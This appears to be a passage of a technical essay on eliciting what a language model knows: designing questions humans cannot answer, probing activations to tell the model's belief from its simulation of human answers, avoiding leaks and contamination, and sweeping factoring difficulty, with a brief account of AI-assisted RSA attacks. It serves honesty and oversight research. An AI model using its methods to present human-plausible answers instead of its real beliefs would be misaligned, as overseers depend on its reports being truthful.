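Li and colleagues gave models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult students would find them. GPT-5's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with the measured difficulty, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The older GPT-4.1 did better, at 0.44. The more advanced models tended to overestimate the students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites the same bias in ten models on a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as a weak student, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. Averaging GPT-5's estimates over several imagined levels of student ability raised its correlation to 0.47, so it may help to ask about humans in several ways.

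A model can also report that a simulated person doesn't know something, yet use that knowledge when answering as that person. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products, ingredients and organisations. When asked directly, the simulated respondents never claimed to know them. Yet they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names. The experiment had no human respondents for comparison, and people might also react a little differently to real and invented names.

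*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested characters played by language models in 480 scenes. Characters played by 11 open-weight models used facts they could not have heard, and did so 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, even though most of the models could correctly say what the character perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. Leaving the hidden fact out of the prompt prevented the mistake, but that isn't possible when the fact is stored in the model's parameters.

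Leaks make the predicted accuracy higher than people's actual accuracy. It may not be too high as an estimate of h, though, because the human-answer feature could have the same leak. These experiments can't show whether it does, since they covered only what the models wrote, not their activations. If the feature does leak, it will be right on some questions that no real person can answer correctly. It therefore seems prudent to plan with the higher of the two estimates of h, one from the collected answers and the other from the model's predictions.

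### Whether people can still write hard enough questions

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, argue that people can no longer reliably write and verify questions that are hard for the best models. They describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which at least one of these tasks is beyond people: reliably writing such questions, verifying a proposed answer, judging a whole solution, or telling a hard question from an ambiguous one. Their main evidence is how quickly models master mathematics benchmarks. Models took about three years to pass 90% on a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021, but one model scored 93.3% on a 2025 competition as soon as the problems came out.

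Marro and colleagues propose that models write the questions and also look for errors in each other's answers. A critic has to point to something specific, such as a counterexample or a false step. A panel of models judges the claim, and people decide if the panel disagrees. An answer counts as correct if no critic can show it is wrong. They tried this with eight models, each of which wrote a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores in three competitions written by people. The ranking hardly changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges.

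This may be good enough for ranking models, but an answer that has survived criticism is not a trusted label. All the critics may have missed the same error, or a critic may have found it and failed to convince the judges. The second kind of mistake tends to favour answers that people find plausible. A verified counterexample is much better, because it shows that an answer is false whatever people think. The method could therefore supply labels for false statements. We would need true statements from somewhere else, because otherwise a candidate that calls everything false would get a perfect score.

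The argument is also weaker for questions whose answers people can check without understanding how to reach them. For example, whoever asks about the two book reviews can check the answer in the payment book without any expertise in literary style.

### How a question expires

Suppose a historian publishes an article about the payment book and names the reviewer. This doesn't affect a model trained before the article appeared, unless the model can search the web. A later model may have been trained on the article. The best-informed author it simulates would then know the answer too, so the question would be useless for that model. Publishing the question set with its answers can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues mention that their questions may have been in GPT-5-mini's training data, since many of the questions relied on public datasets. It is unclear how often an answer has to appear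 in the training data before a model predicts that people know it.

The date to record is when the answer first appeared in any accessible text, which may be long before anyone wrote the question. That date should fall after the model's training cutoff (the date of the newest text it learned from), unless the answer is still unpublished. A margin of several months is sensible, because a stated cutoff may not cover later stages of training. Before paying for a human baseline, it is worth searching for the answer under other descriptions and in other languages, since a question that seems new in English may have been answered decades ago in Hungarian.

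The answers should stay offline and out of any service that may train on its customers' text. If outsiders need proof that nobody changed the answers later, the question writers can publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the answer file. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise someone could recover a short list of yes/no answers by trying every combination.

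Each new model requires a new search for published answers and a new set of predicted human answers. If the new model predicts that many more people know the answer than the previous model predicted, the question may no longer be usable. This can happen even if no historian opens the payment book. If a reader asks a chatbot about the two reviews and posts its answer on a forum, later models can learn it as a human answer.

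## Checking that the model knows the answer

A model can know an answer in at least three senses. When asked whether the same person wrote two unsigned reviews, it may answer correctly after several pages of written reasoning. It may answer correctly in a single pass, the computation a model does before its first output token. Or it may answer wrongly even though someone could read the right answer from its activations.

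A probe on the bare question can work only if the answer is in the activations when the model has read only the question and a proposed answer. The model doesn't have to output that answer. Still, a right answer in a single pass is good evidence that the activations contain it, because the scores of the possible next words are weighted sums of activations in the last layer. If the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" tends to be higher when the correct answer is yes, at least one direction in that layer separates the two cases. A right answer after long reasoning is much weaker evidence, because the model may have worked it out only while reasoning.

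### What written reasoning changes

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models from activations at different points in the reasoning. The probes were accurate from early on for broad exam questions that mostly need recall, but for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond they started near chance and improved gradually as the models wrote. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model artificial puzzles on which guessing succeeds 18% of the time. The model got 98.7% right after writing out its reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt found the answer only 17.8% of the time.

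The activations change because every token the model writes passes through all the layers, and later tokens can use what earlier ones computed. Even meaningless tokens help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% when the model answered directly. Real reasoning helped more, mainly because it brought up related facts. When the researchers gave the model a short list of those facts and switched reasoning off, most of the gain remained.

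Probing the model after it has reasoned can stop the question from separating the two features. The reasoning is then part of the text, and a person who read it might find it convincing. If the model predicts this, the human-answer feature will also represent the right answer.

The probe may also pick up something other than the model's conclusion. Just before the model named a wrong candidate in its reasoning, Han and colleagues could read that candidate from the activations with 96.6% accuracy, but could read the model's eventual answer with only 22.1% accuracy (chance was 18.6%). When they used another model, other questions and another kind of probe, the eventual answer was easier to read than the next candidate, but they couldn't determine which change was responsible.

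A direction that tracks truth on bare questions can reverse as the text gets longer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted such a direction to simple factual questions in Google's Gemma 3 27B. After a few exchanges in which the user declared an "opposite day", false answers landed on the "true" side. Including opposite-day examples when fitting the direction made it more robust, but it still reversed for questions about consciousness in a replayed conversation about whether the model was conscious. Unrelated factual questions were mostly unaffected in that conversation. These experiments used conversations, so it is unclear whether a long argument for the wrong author would have the same effect.

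The tests below should therefore run with reasoning switched off, and with the question worded exactly as in the texts for the probe.

### Repeated sampling

The simplest test is to ask the model the same question many times and count the right answers. One question is not enough, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still say "yes" twenty times out of twenty. If it did this on every yes/no question, it would seem to know the answers to half of them.

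Suppose we ask a model 100 yes-or-no questions, half of them with the answer "yes", and take its most common response to each. A model that guesses gets 63 or more right only 0.6% of the time, so 63 is a reasonable pass mark. A model that passes may still be no better than people. If people score 60% on the same questions, the model needs about 72 right to beat them as clearly as 63 beats guessing.

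Open questions make a better test because lucky guesses are rarer. If we ask who wrote the review and the model names the right person in more than half of its responses, it probably knows the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) used this threshold with eight responses per question. Many studies instead report pass@k, the share of questions with at least one right answer in k attempts. Pass@k shows whether a model can produce the right answer at all, but it is useless for yes/no questions, since a model guessing at random would pass 99.9% of them in ten attempts.

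The main source of false positives is educated guessing. For example, a model might always name the magazine's most prolific reviewer and be right whenever that person wrote the piece. Using a question set in which each reviewer is the correct answer equally often removes this advantage.

It is safer to test the model on some questions of a given kind and use other questions of that kind to choose among the candidate features. If we chose using only the questions that the model got right, a model that just guessed would still leave us with about 50 of the 100 questions, and it would appear to know the answers to all of them. A feature that represents the word the model is about to output would then score 100%, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

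### Answer probabilities on contrast pairs

Counting responses doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. For a contrast pair, which has one text answering "Yes" and one answering "No", we can ask the model after each text whether it is true, and measure the log-odds of "True" over "False". We then subtract the log-odds for the "No" text from the log-odds for the "Yes" text. The difference should be higher for questions whose answer is yes.

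The usual summary is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random question with the answer "yes" gets a higher number than a random question with the answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and with 50 questions of each kind it exceeds about 0.64 only 1% of the time.

The AUC is unaffected by a constant preference for one word, which can be extreme. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, by asking it whether a candidate conclusion followed from the premises of a logical argument. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning.

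The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But its preference for "yes" was usually stronger when the conclusion was valid (AUC 0.887). On average, that preference was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold below which it would answer "no". Moving only that threshold raised accuracy to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had about the same effect.

A linear probe on the activations reached an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. Only the second figure is comparable with an accuracy of 50%. When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, it got 90.2% right, about the same as the probe did without any reasoning. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead over the answer probabilities shrank to about 0.01. So for larger models, the probabilities may reveal nearly everything a linear probe would, at least on tasks like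 this one.

The probe could get about two thirds of its advantage over chance from the candidate sentence alone, probably because a negated sentence often sounds less plausible. It scored 0.962 with the right premises, 0.828 with the premises of a different argument, and 0.817 when Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that nothing in the text could show whether the conclusion followed. The premises mattered much more when the change only swapped the roles of the same words, as in turning "the server calls the client" into "the client calls the server". In those cases, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

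Whether we use answer probabilities or probes, we should therefore first check that plausible wording isn't producing a false positive. In our example, we would delete the two reviews and ask again whether the same person wrote both. If the model still beats chance, something in the rest of the question reveals the answer.

Villuri and colleagues removed the problem altogether in a second task. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the candidate sentence states its final position. Every false position was the true end of another path, so the sentence alone gave no clue to whether it was true (AUC of exactly 0.500). On paths of four to six moves, the probe did little better than chance (0.581). On paths of two or three moves, it reached 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the answer probabilities. Questions about who wrote a review can use the same design, with the true author of one review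 as the false candidate for another.

### Stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 100, works even when the developer doesn't reveal probabilities. If confidence is a sign of knowledge, right answers should come with higher confidence than wrong ones. The measure is again the AUC, this time for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With 50 of each, the pass mark is again about 0.64.

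Many models' stated confidence is a poor sign of whether they know the answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a task about the age of an author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed so much between models that the number mainly showed which model had answered. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of a model's probabilities over the possible next tokens in a single pass is a much better sign of whether the answer is correct.

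Ranking models by their confidence can put them in the wrong order of accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading test in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher average confidence than Anthropic's Fable 5 (98 versus 89) but was right less often (84% versus 97% of the time).

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the most favourable result. For five reasoning models, stated confidence correlated with the actual chance of being right at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But confidence changed too little between easy and hard questions. Reasoning models also normally work out an answer before they rate their confidence in it, so a high rating is weak evidence about what they know in a single pass.

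The main false positive is a model that reports high confidence on every question. Asking for confidence takes little compute and requires no verified answers, so it may still help decide which questions to check first.

### A probe trained on verified answers

The most direct test is to train a linear probe on some questions with verified answers and score it on others. With 100 held-out questions, the pass mark is again 63, and the probe should also clearly beat one that is given the candidate answer but not the evidence.

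Training a probe takes many labels, and verified answers to questions that people can't answer are scarce, so the labels can come from ordinary questions. A probe trained on these may pick up the human-answer feature and fail on the hard questions, so failure doesn't show that the model lacks the answers. But if the probe succeeds on questions where people do no better than chance, the model very probably has the answers.

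False positives arise mainly when the probe computes the answer itself. Suppose the question is which of two numbers is larger. If the activations represent the size of each number along its own direction, a linear probe can learn from labelled examples to subtract one from the other, even if the model never compared them. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property that is computable from the input.

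*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe contributes to its own accuracy. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task in which every word had a random tag. The model can't have learnt these tags, so accuracy on the control task shows how much the probe can memorise. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

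| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy but lost most of its selectivity. Training on fewer examples made probes more selective on this task. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

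Such a control can overturn an apparent success. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe for an object's colour had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, but the same kind of probe reached 88.2% on control labels. Six probes would have passed on accuracy alone but failed this comparison.

A truth probe needs a slightly different control, in which the random labels belong to something that recurs across questions, such as the author's name. If we gave each question its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of questions it hadn't seen, so every probe would pass. If a probe learns random labels for authors about as well as it learns the truth, it may only have memorised which names went with "true".

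*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a random task is unlike any real language task, because the best way to solve it is pure memorising. This matters here because a probe that is bad at memorising may still be good at subtracting two numbers. Training the probe on other subjects is probably better protection. If a probe learnt only from questions about rivers and chemistry and then answers questions about who wrote a review, it had no chance to learn about literary style, so the model must have worked out the answer. Using few labels also gives the probe less chance to learn the subject itself, as long as there are enough to find the direction.

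A probe can fail even when the model knows the answer, because the answer may lie in another layer, at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance throughout the reasoning, while probes that combined many tokens succeeded. Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations and confirmed that their probe could detect it even at a tenth of full strength. A check like this makes a negative result more informative, although the model's own signal might look different from the artificial one.

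### Facts that models hold but do not produce

To compare what a model outputs with what its activations contain, we need a definition of knowledge that covers both. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from a question with some right answers and some plausible wrong ones. A scoring function S uses the model to give each answer a number. The degree of knowledge K is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, that S puts in the right order:

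K = (number of pairs with S(right) > S(wrong)) / (number of pairs)

The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question. If K = 1, the model knows the fact perfectly according to S. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is easy to get wrong because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. When answers were scored by the probability that the model would generate them, the right answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs (K = 0.375). When the model was asked whether each answer was correct, and the score was the probability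 of "True", the right answer scored higher in five. With a linear probe, it scored higher in all eight.

Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when the right answer also had to have a probability below 1%.

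A badly placed threshold, like the one that made Qwen3-0.6B say "yes" to everything, can't explain this gap, because K depends only on the order of the answers to a single question. But some of the gap may come from the probe's training on about 2,000 questions of the same four types, since the scores based on output probabilities had no such training.

Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models, without looking at activations. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text before it in the original article, and as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

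OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 26–34% in a single pass. Reasoning let models trained for it recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For most models, reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but not when it only had to pick the answer from a list.

That is encouraging for contrast pairs, which also show the model a finished answer. It means a test with open questions will reject some questions that are usable. The facts themselves would not make usable questions, since anyone can look them up in Wikipedia. It is also unclear how many encoded facts a probe could detect from the question alone, because the test for encoding gives the model a long passage of the original article as a reminder.

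### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

A statement can also be neither true nor false to a model, according to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026). A statement is true for a model if the information stored in the model gives it enough support to reach some threshold, and false if that information gives its negation enough support. If both fall short, the statement is neither. The paper's example is "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false but may be neither true nor false for a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau.

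A two-way probe has to classify such a statement as true or false, sometimes with an output far from 0.5. The two losses of CCS even train the probe to do this. An output of 0.5 is ambiguous, because it can mean that the model has no information or that the probe fails to detect information the model has.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained three linear probes, one each for true, false and neither, and combined their outputs into three probabilities. They tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" class they used invented names, such as the city of Staakess in Marbate. They found a third signal distinct from those for true and false, which weren't exact opposites. However, part of the third signal may just reflect how unfamiliar the invented names are. A harder test would use real people and places about which the model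 lacks the relevant fact.

If a probe is trained on labels from a map, and half of the cities were absent from the model's training data, the probe learns to reproduce the map. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by training their probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly.

It helps to include some questions about reviewers who never existed. If a two-way probe is confident about these, its confidence about real reviewers isn't evidence that the model knows the answer. These questions can cause trouble, though, if they end up in the training data of a label-free search. With a three-way probe, a usable question should give "true" for one text of the contrast pair and "false" for the other. If both texts give "neither", the question should be dropped.

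### Knowledge that never reaches sentences

All of these tests present the model with sentences. Burns worried that a model might have superhuman knowledge but never connect it to language, so that it doesn't work out whether a given sentence is true. He compared such a model to MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess far better than people but whose concepts have no link to words.

In our example, the model might use a reviewer's small habits to predict the next comma without ever representing the claim that one person wrote both reviews. One way to look for this is to compare how probable the model finds the second review after reading the first with how probable it finds it after reading other writers' reviews of the same books. If the first review raises that probability most, the model has probably picked up something about the author's style. If every probe for "the same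 person wrote both" is still at chance, the model's information about style may have no simple connection to that claim.

Villuri and colleagues saw a small version of the problem in their experiments. They asked models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, instead of "yes" and "no". With one order of the options, the AUC of a 4-billion-parameter model's answer probabilities was 0.03, which is almost perfectly backwards. The model had separated valid conclusions from invalid ones but gave them the wrong letters.

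Burns thought it would be much easier to get a model to consider whether a sentence is true than to get it to say whether it is. For example, a prompt could suggest that the text might come from a truthful author with superhuman knowledge. This should have the same effect as the prompt full of correct answers in his thought experiment.

Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers behind the vault problem, replied that this worried him most, especially once training on human text no longer ties a model's beliefs to human sentences. He was interested in whether such methods would work on Go programs, which never learnt from true sentences. He thought the simplicity of the readout, the computation that turns the model's internal state into an honest answer, matters more than whether a method uses labels.

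If the model represents truth along a single direction, answering honestly is simpler than almost any way of computing answers that merely look true, so both label-free searches and probes trained on labels should work. If reading the truth out of the model takes a long computation, a method that prefers simple solutions may find a human simulator first, with or without labels. Testing on everyday questions can't show how simple the readout is, but a linear probe that passes on questions no human can answer would be direct evidence that the readout is simple for such questions.

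## Setting the difficulty so that the problem is not beyond the model

It is easy to make questions that people can't answer if the model doesn't have to be able to answer them either. Factoring is the standard example. A computer can multiply two large random primes in a fraction of a second, and whoever keeps the primes can check any claim about them. Someone who sees only the product and has no computer can't recover the primes.

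A yes/no question about N might be "Is the second-lowest bit of the smaller factor 1?" In binary, every odd number ends in 1, and the bit before that is 1 if the number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The answer is yes for 77 = 7 × 11, because 7 is 111 in binary, and no for 65 = 5 × 13, because 5 is 101. Large primes are split almost evenly between the two cases, so always answering "yes" is right about half the time.

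If the model can't factor N, its activations contain nothing about the answer. The belief feature, the human-answer feature and every other candidate are then right half the time. The labels can't show which candidate is the belief feature, but someone who doesn't notice this may still pick the one that scores highest. If 1,024 candidates are independently right half the time on 20 such questions, the best one typically gets 17 right, an apparent accuracy of 85%.

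Mixing questions beyond the model with good ones also increases the number of questions needed to choose between two candidates. With a = 0.95 and h = 0.50, about four questions are enough. If half of the questions are beyond the model and nobody knows which half, a falls to 0.725 and about 21 questions are needed.

### Why showing the factors does not help

Adding the factors to the prompt would make the question easier for people as well as for the model. The prompt could be "8,633 = 89 × 97. Is the second-lowest bit of the smaller factor 1?" Anyone who reads it, including the model, can work out that 89 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer is no. Even if the primes had 300 digits each, a person would need only the last two digits of the smaller one. Both features would therefore give the same answer, as they did for the signed reviews.

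The factors are what computer scientists call a certificate, extra information that makes an answer quick to check. Certificates are useful in debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, because the judge is supposed to end up knowing the answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system proving that a logical formula has a solution by showing the solution. When we are choosing between candidates, people must not know the answer, so only whoever checks the answers should have the certificate.

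### How to sweep the size

We can avoid questions beyond the model by measuring where its ability ends. We fix one form of question, with "yes" and "no" equally common at every size, and write perhaps 100 new questions at each of several sizes. For factoring, the size is the number of digits in each prime. We can double it until the model does no better than chance, then test the sizes in between.

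At each problem size, we test the model in a single pass, with the same wording as in the contrast pairs, and again after written reasoning. We also test people, with a stated amount of time and stated tools. A size is usable if the model beats chance in a single pass and people don't. Success with reasoning can't make a size usable, but it helps explain a failure in the single pass.

The people in the sweep can't have factoring software. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) lists how long factoring takes with an existing program. On one processor core, a 100-digit number takes about one hour and a 150-digit number takes 11,664 hours. Every ten extra digits multiply the time by six or seven. But we can't use factoring questions, or any other questions with checkable answers, to rule out a feature that represents a person who has run the program.

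With 100 questions, we can use the earlier pass mark of 63, which a guesser reaches 0.6% of the time. But across ten sizes, a guesser has a 6% chance of passing at least once, so any size that looks usable needs a second batch of questions. We could also wrongly conclude that people are guessing, because a group whose true accuracy is 60% reaches 63 out of 100 only about 30% of the time. With 400 questions, the equivalent pass mark is about 225, which the same group would reach about 94% of the time. If several sizes seem usable, the best one is probably the one with the largest gap between the model's accuracy and people's.

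### A sweep with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how many of 100 factoring questions the model and the majority of a group of people might get right.

| Digits in each prime | Model, single pass | Model, with reasoning | People, 10 seconds | People, 5 minutes with paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 | 100 | 56 | 94 |
| 3 | 57 | 99 | 51 | 66 |
| 4 | 49 | 93 | 48 | 52 |
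| 5 | 52 | 71 | 50 | 49 |
| 10 | 50 | 51 | 53 | 50 |

No size of prime is usable if people have five minutes and paper. In a single pass, the model is accurate enough only with two-digit primes, where people get 94 right by trying one divisor after another. With four-digit primes, the model beats people by 93 to 52 when it can reason, but it gets only 49 in a single pass, so a probe on the bare question would find nothing.

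Two-digit primes seem to become usable if people have only ten seconds to answer. This works only if the human-answer feature represents people in a hurry. If it represents someone who had time to do the divisions, the model will predict that this person can answer whenever the model can, and both features would then score about 78.

Villuri and colleagues' experiment with an ant on a grid had the same problem. The probe was already close to chance on paths of four to six moves, which anyone can follow on squared paper.

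### Leaks that look like knowledge

A model can beat chance on these questions without factoring anything, for example when one of the primes is small. If one of them is 3, the model only has to know that a number is divisible by 3 when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The size of N is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. A factoring challenge from the research group Epoch AI, described below, estimates the difficulty of a number with one small factor from the size of that factor. Question writers can guard against this problem by drawing both primes at random from the same range. The primes shouldn't be too close together either. For example, 9,991 is 100² − 3², so it is easy to factor into 97 × 103.

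The last digits of N can also reveal the answer. Suppose we asked whether the two factors have the same second-lowest bit. They do whenever N leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, which we can tell from its last two digits. The question about the smaller factor alone doesn't have this problem, because either answer is possible for either remainder. To look for such leaks, we can train a simple classifier on the first and last few digits of N and see whether it predicts the answers to new questions. If it does, we have to change the form of the question.

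A model can also answer a question about a product correctly after miscalculating the product. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, studied the mistakes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on products of numbers up to 99. For the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, 127 of the 141 wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, so their last digit was right. Asking whether the product is even would give this model credit for calculations it got wrong. If the question gives a product to check, the wrong products should have the right last digit and be roughly the right size.

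A more obvious leak is that one answer can be far more common than the other. Only 42 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten parentheses are balanced, meaning that every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one, so a model that always answers "not balanced" is right 96% of the time. Using equal numbers of balanced and unbalanced strings at every length removes this advantage. The unbalanced strings should also contain as many opening as closing parentheses, or the model can identify them just by counting.

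Finally, the training data may contain the answers. The factors of many famous challenge numbers are on the web, so a model may have memorised them and may also predict that people know them. Drawing new primes at random avoids this if the primes are large, but if they are small there may be no unseen examples left, because tables of factors cover them all. In that case, we can check whether the model does better on examples that are more common on the web. Sato did this for multiplication and found a rank correlation between frequency and accuracy of 0.27 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but only 0.04 for the largest. The larger model therefore seems to rely less on memorised answers and more on calculation.

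The sweep is also a check on all of these at once. If a model still scores above chance at sizes far beyond what it can solve by reasoning, the most likely explanation is a leak that nobody has thought of.

### The zero-error horizon

Sato proposes a strict measure of where a model's ability ends, the zero-error horizon. It is the largest size n such that the model solves every problem of size n or smaller. For a fixed model, type of problem and prompt, let Tₙ be the set of all problems up to size n, and let C be the set of problems the model gets right when it always outputs its most probable token. The horizon is

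ZEH = max{n : Tₙ ⊆ C}

Sato measured the horizon, the largest size up to which a model makes no errors, for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. The prompt asked for the answer alone. In multiplication, where size means the larger of the two numbers, the horizon was 126. The model got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. For balanced parentheses, the horizon was 10. The model accepted a string of 11 parentheses as balanced, although an odd number of them can't pair up. It was even worse at telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and failed on 11000.

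These results suggest that exact, mechanical tasks are a poor source of usable questions, though newer models may well do better. The model started making mistakes on problems that people can still solve easily. A person with paper can work out 127 × 82 in a minute and can check 11 parentheses by counting them.

For a sweep, however, the zero-error horizon is stricter than necessary, because we need to know where accuracy drops to chance, and that can be far beyond the first mistake. The largest Qwen2.5 model has a horizon of only 42 in multiplication, but gets 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right. The horizon is more useful for telling calculation from memory, because a long horizon suggests that the model has learnt a procedure. A model that had memorised a random 99% of all products would make one mistake on average among the 100 products up to 10 × 10, so its horizon would probably be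 below 10.

The horizon also depends on how the prompt is worded. Sato tried five prompts that all asked for the same products, and the horizon of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ranged from 26 to 43. A sweep that uses one wording may therefore give the wrong range for contrast pairs that use another.

### What AI could factor in late 2026

The factoring records that AI helped set in 2026 don't show that a model can factor large numbers by itself. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude in September to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs). The software then factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years of computation. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes this and two other records from the same year to faster engineering, with no new mathematics. The factors came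 from the program's calculations and were never in Claude's activations while it read the number, so a probe couldn't have found them.

A new algorithm would be a bigger step. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* asks for a program that is faster than the best known methods, and Epoch AI lists the problem as unsolved. There are three methods to choose from, the elliptic-curve method, the quadratic sieve and the general number field sieve, and a program has to beat only one of them on the sizes where that method is fastest. The program has 30 minutes for up to 20 numbers. For each number it factors, the test estimates how long the best known method would have needed on a single core, and divides this by the program's time. The result counts only if it is above

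16 × 10 × 1,000 = 160,000

The 16 allows for the program using several cores, the 10 allows for errors in the estimate, and the 1,000 is the improvement Epoch AI wants from the algorithm itself. A program that spends all 30 minutes on one number therefore has to factor something that would take the best known method about nine years. Epoch AI acknowledges that such a strict test may reject notable improvements, so the lack of a solution doesn't rule out progress.

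In November, Google DeepMind published two results on RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures that depends on factoring being hard. Both concern 1,024-bit keys, which standards bodies no longer allow for new signatures. The details below come from Antipov's Russian-language article *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026).

In the first result, two AI agents repeated a signature-forging attack that another group had carried out in September, and reduced the computation it needs from 1,380 core-years to 391, mostly through better code. The attacker has to send about four billion chosen requests to the device that signs messages, and the attack doesn't work if the device computes the hash of each message itself. DeepMind tested it on a software simulation of such a device. The attack never recovers the private key or the factors.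 Factoring the same number directly would take an estimated 500,000 to one million core-years.

The second result is a way to factor many keys together, an idea that Bernstein and Lange (2014) had already developed in *Batch NFS*. The preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key, and each key after that takes about a thirtieth as much. Breaking thirty keys would therefore take about as much work as breaking two does now. This is a theoretical estimate, and nobody had implemented the algorithm when Antipov wrote. Neither result made it practical to factor a 1,024-bit number, and Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure.

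This became less clear a month later, when Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected systems or publish their methods. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA is affected.

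Nobody outside these companies can be sure how hard factoring still is, so whoever builds a question set should measure the difficulty for each model. But even a much faster algorithm would probably need far more steps than a model can carry out in a single pass. Such an algorithm would help people with a computer as much as it would help a model that can run programs.

### Why learned regularities are a better place to look

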